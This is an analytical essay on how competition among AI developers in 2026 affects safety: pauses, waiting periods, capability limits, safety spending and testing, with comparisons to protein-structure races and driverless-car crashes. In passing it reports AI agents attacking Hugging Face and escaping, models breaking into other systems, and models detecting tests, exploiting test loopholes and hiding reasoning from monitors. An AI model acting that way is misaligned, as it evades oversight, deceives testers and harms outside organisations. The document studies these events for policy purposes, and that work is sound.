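Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer. If each generation must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most about 26 can follow one another in a year, even if training takes no time. Generations now take much longer than 14 days, so the wait currently changes little, but it would matter if recursive self-improvement became very fast. Even then, older models could keep doing research during the wait.

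Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect and block attempts at misuse. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" but gave no figure. But Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had released new models in recent months, including updates to its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable. Either the pause began after those releases or it does not cover every kind of release.

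Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. One day's price is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Part of the rise may have come before the essay appeared, and the shares had been falling from a first-day peak that valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. There was also other news, including a paper by Anthropic on using its models to break encryption. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors would severely punish any company that put safety first for six weeks.

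### Plans to slow down together

Amodei had first called for a slower pace in September, more than two months before Anthropic delayed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

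He did not think a pause would have made sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. In his view, even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model also assumes that developers learn about safety while they wait.

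The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like its employees have, as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

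Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. The agreement between companies is the hard part, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. Altman said companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law.

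The US government chose safety checks on AI developers but no limit on how fast they could work. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In Gan's model, audits of this kind lower the risk but also lead developers to speed up.

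On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability they would not pass until they could monitor their models better. Altman and Brockman made this OpenAI's position on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. They wrote that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before each further step. They added that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

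Amodei's second essay proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, including those they use only internally, submit to mandatory testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) puts this wait at 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. That would allow at most four to six generations a year. Finally, the law would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

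| Plan (2026) | Does it limit speed? | What it requires developers to show | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps, September | Yes, if companies and governments agree on limits | Their safety practices, to embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to evaluators |
| White House Accord, September | No | Their internal controls, to an outside auditor | Six companies have signed; voluntary |
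| Pachocki's common limits, November | Yes, at a capability threshold | Better understanding and monitoring of models | Proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's principles, November | Yes, at successive thresholds | Adequate safeguards before each step | Proposal |
| Amodei's five elements, November | Yes, through a waiting period and thresholds | Risk assessments and test results; practices to evaluators | Proposed law; Anthropic follows parts of it |

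A waiting period slows every developer each time it builds a new frontier model, whereas a threshold slows developers only once they reach it, and they might hurry to get there. But once the leader has to stop at the threshold, the others can catch up, so reaching it first is worth less. OpenAI's proposal would therefore reduce the first-mover advantage as well as the speed of development, if everyone stopped at the same threshold.

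Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### A measure for a common limit

Developers can respect a common limit only if they measure capability in the same way. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before a model's later training, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is

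−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A lower value means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. The probabilities in the table follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

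| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

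Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This unpredictability is a reason to set a limit before models reach the next range of scores, but it also casts doubt on whether anyone can tell which score is dangerous.

Companies also can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −91 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.91, like GPT-4, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.70 and appears close to having abilities nobody has seen. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens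 would remove this difference, but it would not help if one company had trained on the test passage.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different data and would have to agree on a method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). He also notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity score. A company that stopped at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in other ways. This may be why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

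Still, the measure has an advantage over counting chips, because developers now make much of their progress by using the same computing power more efficiently. Publishing the scores also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since it showed competitors how far the company had come. A day after the proposal, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from other developers.

### Weaker promises and voluntary delays

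Competition weakened the developers' written promises. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes its restraint depend on its lead over competitors, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival's release.

The companies' actions in 2026 fit this account less well. The longest delay came from Anthropic, nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. The new policy probably did not require the delay, since Amodei was saying at the time that his American competitors were only a few months behind, which is hardly a significant lead. OpenAI added safeguards during its pauses, although its framework would have let it remove some under certain conditions. In September, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

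Weakening the promises may still matter, because a company that chooses to delay one year can choose differently the next without breaking any promise. Under the 2023 pledge, outsiders could say in advance what should make Anthropic stop. Now its managers decide each time, when they already know what they would lose by delaying and how close their rivals are.

The delays show that companies can slow down despite competition, but not that competition has little effect. OpenAI paused after its own systems failed, and a company with no rivals and no concern for the public might also stop training models that kept escaping. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, since nothing forced it to act. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion, and it might have found the same delay harder to afford in the summer. It also used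 the time to set up more secure computing systems, which it might have needed before training anyway.

Nobody can observe how long these pauses would have lasted without rivals. OpenAI wants common standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage." This suggests its leaders see competition as a reason to be less cautious than they would like, though a company that wanted its competitors to slow down would also say this.

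### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can raise safety as well as lower it. He says a company that stays near the front while working carefully can lead others to follow, in what he calls a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and may also copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

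Amodei admits that although leading gives a company more influence, it also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, argues that this drawback is too great. He says Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence in order to draw them into a race towards better safety, but he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He also questions whether Anthropic needs to be ahead at all, since by Amodei's own account a company that is not in the lead can still have some influence. Finally, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want a job there, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

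Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support both of them. OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps for other companies. Delaying training gives rivals time to catch up, while hosting evaluators does not. When Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released a new one, and on 1 December Gangwar was still asking whether any other company would follow Anthropic. A few months and a handful of decisions can't settle the matter, but so far competitors have been quicker to copy Anthropic's practices when doing so would delay them less.

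If developers copy Anthropic when it adopts a stricter practice, they might also take its decision to drop the pause pledge as permission to promise less. Nothing in Amodei's argument implies that they would copy only the good examples.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Some critics think the leading companies want a slower race because they are winning it. Alberto describes a range of reactions to Amodei's first essay, including the view that it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic delayed its next model after the sale, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only wanted publicity for the sale. But the delay does not rule out a commercial motive, because investors who bought the shares may value a reputation for safety.

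Different rules affect competitors differently. Suppose embedded evaluators and the required reports cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million in revenue. Such requirements favour large companies, unless the law exempts small ones or applies only to frontier models. A waiting period or a capability threshold instead holds back the leader and gives followers time to catch up.

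Some of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development would hold back Chinese competitors in particular, including restrictions on advanced chips and on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whatever his reasons for proposing them, these restrictions would protect the leading American developers while they slowed down.

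Other parts of his plan offer Anthropic no such protection. He wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he opposes any rule that would shield a company from lawsuits because it had followed the regulations. A company mainly seeking protection would benefit more from a single national law that overrode state laws and limited its liability.

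## How much developers spend on safety: money, compute, staff and testing time

The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so most of what developers do for safety is everyday spending on computing power, staff and tests. Outsiders can't total this spending because the companies don't publish accounts of it to a common standard. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Some of that presumably went to safety experiments, but the share can't be worked out from the total.

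### What counts as safety spending

A company that wanted to publish its safety spending would first have to decide what to include. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November 2026, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make it harder for hackers to steal a dangerous model. They also protect Anthropic's research secrets, which the company would want to do even if its models were harmless. If the clusters cost $1 billion, for example, the company could justify counting all, some or none of that as safety spending.

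Delaying a release also costs money, but the lost revenue doesn't appear in a budget. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the company's third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, releasing the model six weeks late would cost roughly $780 million in revenue. By comparison, paying 100 researchers $1 million each for a year would cost $100 million. The delay could cost much less if customers bought later, or more if they went to a rival and stayed there.

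Companies also disclose different things to different audiences. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's October prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors want to hear that safety costs little, while critics want evidence of sacrifice. Both statements could be honest, but neither includes an amount that anyone could check.

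### Computing power

The best-known figure for safety computing is the 20% that OpenAI pledged to its new Superalignment team in July 2023. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account.

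They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly dismissed Altman. The shortage may therefore be partly due to a power struggle inside the company as well as competition with other developers.

The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more. If the total doubled every year, the pledged share would fall from 20% to 1.25% after four years.

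Another 20% figure, from August 2026, measures the computing power added by safety monitoring. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring during training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), with AI models watching what other models do. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers. A training run that needed 100 chips now needs 120, a sixth of them for monitoring. If the system covered half of OpenAI's work, it would take about 9% of the company's computing power, and if it covered a tenth, about 2%.

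OpenAI has made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack, but that it had made them more urgent.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing power. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that it had $50 billion in annualised revenue. At that rate, it takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The engineers' time and the pause in training must have cost far more than the computing power.

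Gan's model assumes that developers use 5% of their computing power for safety. The figures above cover only one team, one monitoring system and one investigation, so they don't show whether that share is accurate.

### Staff

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Constantin reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

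We can estimate the second group's share of Anthropic's staff from the company's prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's total revenue over that period was about $35 billion, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. The group's hundred people are about 2% of that total, though they make up a larger share of the technical staff.

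The effect of adding safety staff depends on how many people already work on safety. A hundred more would triple a staff of 50 but increase a staff of 1,000 by only 10%. Transferring people from work on making models more capable changes the balance between speed and safety more than hiring new people does, because it leaves fewer people doing that work. Moving a senior lead could slow it considerably if nobody else can do the job as well.

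The 77% rise in safety contributions at OpenAI has the same weakness, since no starting number is given. Other evidence points to a loss of safety staff in earlier years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* summarises a New Yorker profile of Altman based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had disbanded safety-focused teams, and Altman explained the departures of researchers by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. Members of a disbanded team may continue its work elsewhere in the company, but people who leave take their knowledge with them.

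Outside evaluators work on a much smaller scale. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect a model that tried to do so.

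In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

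### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

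Both explanations could be true. An automated test can run thousands of times overnight, but it only checks for problems somebody has already thought of. People who explore a model for months may find others.

Published periods for three OpenAI models are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Model | Release | Published period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 to 7 months | Testing before release |
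| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's new restrictions over the model's hacking ability to its release |

The seven-month figure for GPT-4 comes from mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, which describes it as a delay for alignment testing. Other testers may have had o3 for longer, and OpenAI had been testing Astra before it imposed the restrictions. The table has too few figures to show whether testing collapsed and then partly recovered.

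The time between training and release is also becoming a poorer measure of testing. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates models during training and requires one safety review before employees can use a model and another before the public can. It says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Testing spread over the whole process could be more thorough than before, even if the last stage were short.

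A week of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could detect a test around half the time.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. The chance that testers see the dangerous behaviour at least once in n trials is

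1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of seeing it in any one trial. If the model recognises none of the tests, p is 1%, and testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. If it recognises half of them, p falls to 0.5%, and they need about 600. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough.

Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning. But Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She was arguing that companies can't slow down on their own, and her summary leaves out what other evidence OpenAI had. If the testers couldn't reach a conclusion, the number of days they spent on the model is a poor measure of how safe it was.

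### Grades from outside experts

Outsiders can't see what companies spend on safety, so some grade the companies on other evidence. The best-known grades appear in the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and organised them into 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Eight outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area.

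| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company did better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds people.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the previous edition did not take all of the company's safety work into account. This is a real limitation, because a company can raise its grade by publishing a document it already had, and one that does good work in private gets little credit. The grades also depend on the judgement of a few experts whom an advocacy organisation chose, though using several reduces any one person's influence.

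Events in 2026 were a partial check on the index. The three best-graded companies were among those whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, so a C+ did not mean that a company had its models under control. The grades could still be right about which companies are more careful, because these three also have some of the most capable models and may be more willing to report what went wrong.

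### Whether effort falls when a rival is close

The evidence that competition lowers safety effort comes mostly from people inside the companies. It includes the shorter tests of 2025 and a February 2026 report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, that OpenAI had moved resources from longer-term research to ChatGPT as its rivals closed in. The report shows competition drawing resources to the current product, but it doesn't show how much safety work lost, because longer-term research includes much besides safety.

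Safety effort rose later in 2026, although rivals were just as close. In August, OpenAI accepted that monitoring would use extra compute. The same week, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's haste. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but three months later it delayed its next model.

But the models had also become more dangerous, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety supporters who had once been its closest allies. Either the danger or the criticism could have raised spending on safety, even if pressure from close rivals was reducing it.

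To find out whether competition shortens safety testing, researchers would need a change in competitive pressure that has nothing to do with safety. For example, a fire at a data centre might delay one company's model by three months, giving its competitors more time without changing how dangerous their own models are. If they then tested for longer than usual, competition had probably been shortening their tests. A rival's surprise release would put developers under more pressure to hurry, but if it also revealed a new danger, they might test for longer even if they feared losing customers.

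One fire wouldn't be enough, because testing periods vary for many reasons. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference between releases with and without a close rival, a common rule of thumb for the number of releases needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where σ is how much testing periods typically vary (their standard deviation) and δ is the difference that competition makes. If periods typically vary by three weeks and a close rival shortens them by three weeks, researchers need about 16 releases in each group. If a rival shortens them by only one week, they need 144. Developers would also have to record the same thing for every release, such as the hours that people spent testing the final version and the computing power they used. The three periods for OpenAI's models don't come close to this.

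### Harms that customers notice and harms to outsiders

Competition may also raise some kinds of safety spending and lower others. As with Tsoy's travel agencies, it can raise spending on preventing harms that customers notice, but not necessarily on preventing harms to outsiders.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly separates product accidents from other accidents. He finds that markets, on top of the threat of lawsuits, already give companies a reason to guard against product accidents and small risks, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurer that would gain from wider use of insurance, though it didn't fund his research.

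Lawsuits could give developers a reason to protect outsiders too, but only up to what a developer can pay. Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets, and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The company can spend $2 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $10 billion on average, but it saves the company only $1 billion, because the company would be bankrupt after paying $100 billion. A company that cared only about money would not spend the $2 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay more than it has.

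Trout thinks competition makes this worse. Companies that fear losing their market put too much of their research money into capability. Safety research costs a lot before it produces anything, and rivals can use the results, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for it. The companies also share a reputation, so an AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would hurt the whole industry, including careful companies. Finally, the most optimistic company is the most likely to take a risk, and it may be the one that has underestimated that risk most.

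The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this account. OpenAI responded with months of expensive work even though Hugging Face was an outsider. The attack was public and easy to trace to OpenAI, and it raised the prospect of new laws. But it was small enough that both companies could survive it and OpenAI could learn from it. A developer that waits for this kind of evidence before spending more on safety will be too late if the first accident is a catastrophe.

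Trout's remedy is to make developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Insurance can make a company more careless because the insurer will pay for the damage, but the insurer can counter this by charging risky companies more, inspecting them and refusing to cover those that ignore its conditions. But competing insurers may underprice the risk to win customers, repeating the developers' race in another industry. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, preferably one they own jointly. Such an insurer would also have a reason to fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone, because the insurer would save money whichever developer used the results.

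He does not expect this to happen without a law. Even with one, the insurer would have to price disasters that have never happened, and its assets would limit what it could pay. Insurance could cover a cyberattack that cost tens of billions of dollars, but a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer would leave most victims without compensation, and premiums would account for only part of the harm.

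## Two races with measured outcomes: protein structures and driverless cars

Two other races have produced the kind of quality and safety measurements that frontier AI still lacks. Biologists racing to publish the shape of a protein upload it to a public database, which scores the quality of every entry. Companies racing to automate driving must report crashes to the US government, so anyone who also knows how far their cars drove can calculate a crash rate.

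### The race to publish a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Biologists use the shape to work out what the protein does or to design a drug that binds to it. To find the shape, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. A team that spends longer on the crystal and the model gets a better structure, but a rival may publish first and take more of the credit.

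Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, expected scientists to rush the most important proteins, because those attract the most rivals. To measure importance independently of how the work turned out, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known before the project began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citations, but structures predicted to get more citations did attract more competition. About 10% of those with the highest predictions ended in a race, compared with under 6% of those with the lowest. A race here means that a second team had already uploaded the same or nearly the same structure when the first team's became public.

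Hill and Stein measured speed as the time from the X-ray session to the upload, which leaves out the months spent growing the crystal. Their quality score combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the team had set aside, and how many angles in the protein chain are physically implausible. Scientists can do little to inflate their own results on these measures.

In university and industry labs, teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to about the bottom quarter. The same lead scientist also did worse work on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, so the gap can't be entirely due to careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins.

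Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for important proteins simply because they are harder to map. They looked at structural genomics groups, which governments and others fund to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have much less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their structures fell less steeply on important proteins than other labs' did, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the decline. They also spent more time on important proteins, while the other labs spent less.

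| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins, competing labs | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same gap, after subtracting the gap in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

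Hill and Stein prefer the 0.4 and think it is probably too low, since the structural genomics groups may compete a little too. The third row relies on human proteins being 3.3 percentage points more likely to lead to a race, probably because of their medical uses. That estimate is right only if competition is the only reason their quality differs. Human proteins are no more complex than others, but a drug company might want one quickly for reasons unrelated to rivals.

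When Hill and Stein simply compared structures that had ended in a race with those that hadn't, they found almost no difference in quality, which doesn't fit well with their other results. They explain that scientists react to rivals they fear, and that a race recorded in the database is a poor guide to that fear. This is plausible in a field where most teams don't know about the other team until it publishes. But it means the finding depends on the indirect comparisons in the table.

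The survey is the only one of these comparisons with random assignment. Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that another team was very probably working on the same project, and others that probably nobody was. About one in ten of those contacted replied, 309 in all. Those told to expect a rival said they would spend a third less time on the project but skip hardly any checks, either because people can work faster without skipping much or because they don't like to admit what they would skip. More than 8,000 researchers in structural biology and other sciences gave broadly similar answers.

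When Hill and Stein counted the best version of each structure ever uploaded, they found that later teams had recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. These repairs were expensive because they usually required a new crystal. In their example, a scientist could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, or rush and reach only 3 in six months (lower is better, and drug designers need about 2.5). If the first scientist rushes, a second who wants 2.5 must still spend the full year, so the two spend 18 months on a job that one could have done in 12. Assuming $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

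### What coming second costs

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates how much these scientists gained by finishing first. In 1,611 races, the paper that came second received 21% fewer citations than the winner, so it still got 44% of the two papers' total. Its authors also received about 20% fewer citations to their later work.

Scientists thought losing a race did much more harm than it did. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who put the chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper at 27%, when it was about 3%. They expected a beaten paper to get 59% fewer citations. Together, these estimates imply an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations. The true figure was about 0.6%, so they overestimated the danger by a factor of roughly 25. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said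 in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped*.

AI developers could be making the same mistake about the prize for automating work first. The biologists could correct theirs by looking up how past races ended, but AI developers have no such record because nobody has yet automated all work.

### Two crashes that ended programmes

Driving is among the first jobs that companies have tried to automate completely, and the official findings on two crashes show which precautions were missing. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the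 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the woman; it takes her at various times for a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 2.5 | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded if it had been on |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes would have activated if they had been on |
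| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises that a crash is imminent but does not brake hard |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had designed the system not to make an emergency stop when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. They relied on the operator to brake in those cases, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's warning and braking systems switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two would clash, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its brakes prevented the crash in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and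 Volvo was testing its own product. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving, so the clash could be solved.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not reviewing companies' safety plans before letting them test.

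Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). With one operator per car, the same staff can test twice as many cars, which a company in a hurry would want. But none of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competition. Uber may have wanted to save money, or thought one person was enough once a new tablet display had made the job simpler. The crash is good evidence that removing precautions can lead to serious harm, but much weaker evidence that competition led Uber to remove them. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

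On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

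Even before the suspension, Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their crash rates in San Francisco, where Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. The comparison counts scrapes as well as serious crashes, and neither company had driven far enough to support firm conclusions about the serious ones.

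### Waymo's crash rate

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but the service was still giving only 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. It reached 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The comparisons of its cars with human drivers have grown as the service has expanded.

| Driverless miles | What the comparison counts | Reduction compared with human drivers |
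|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
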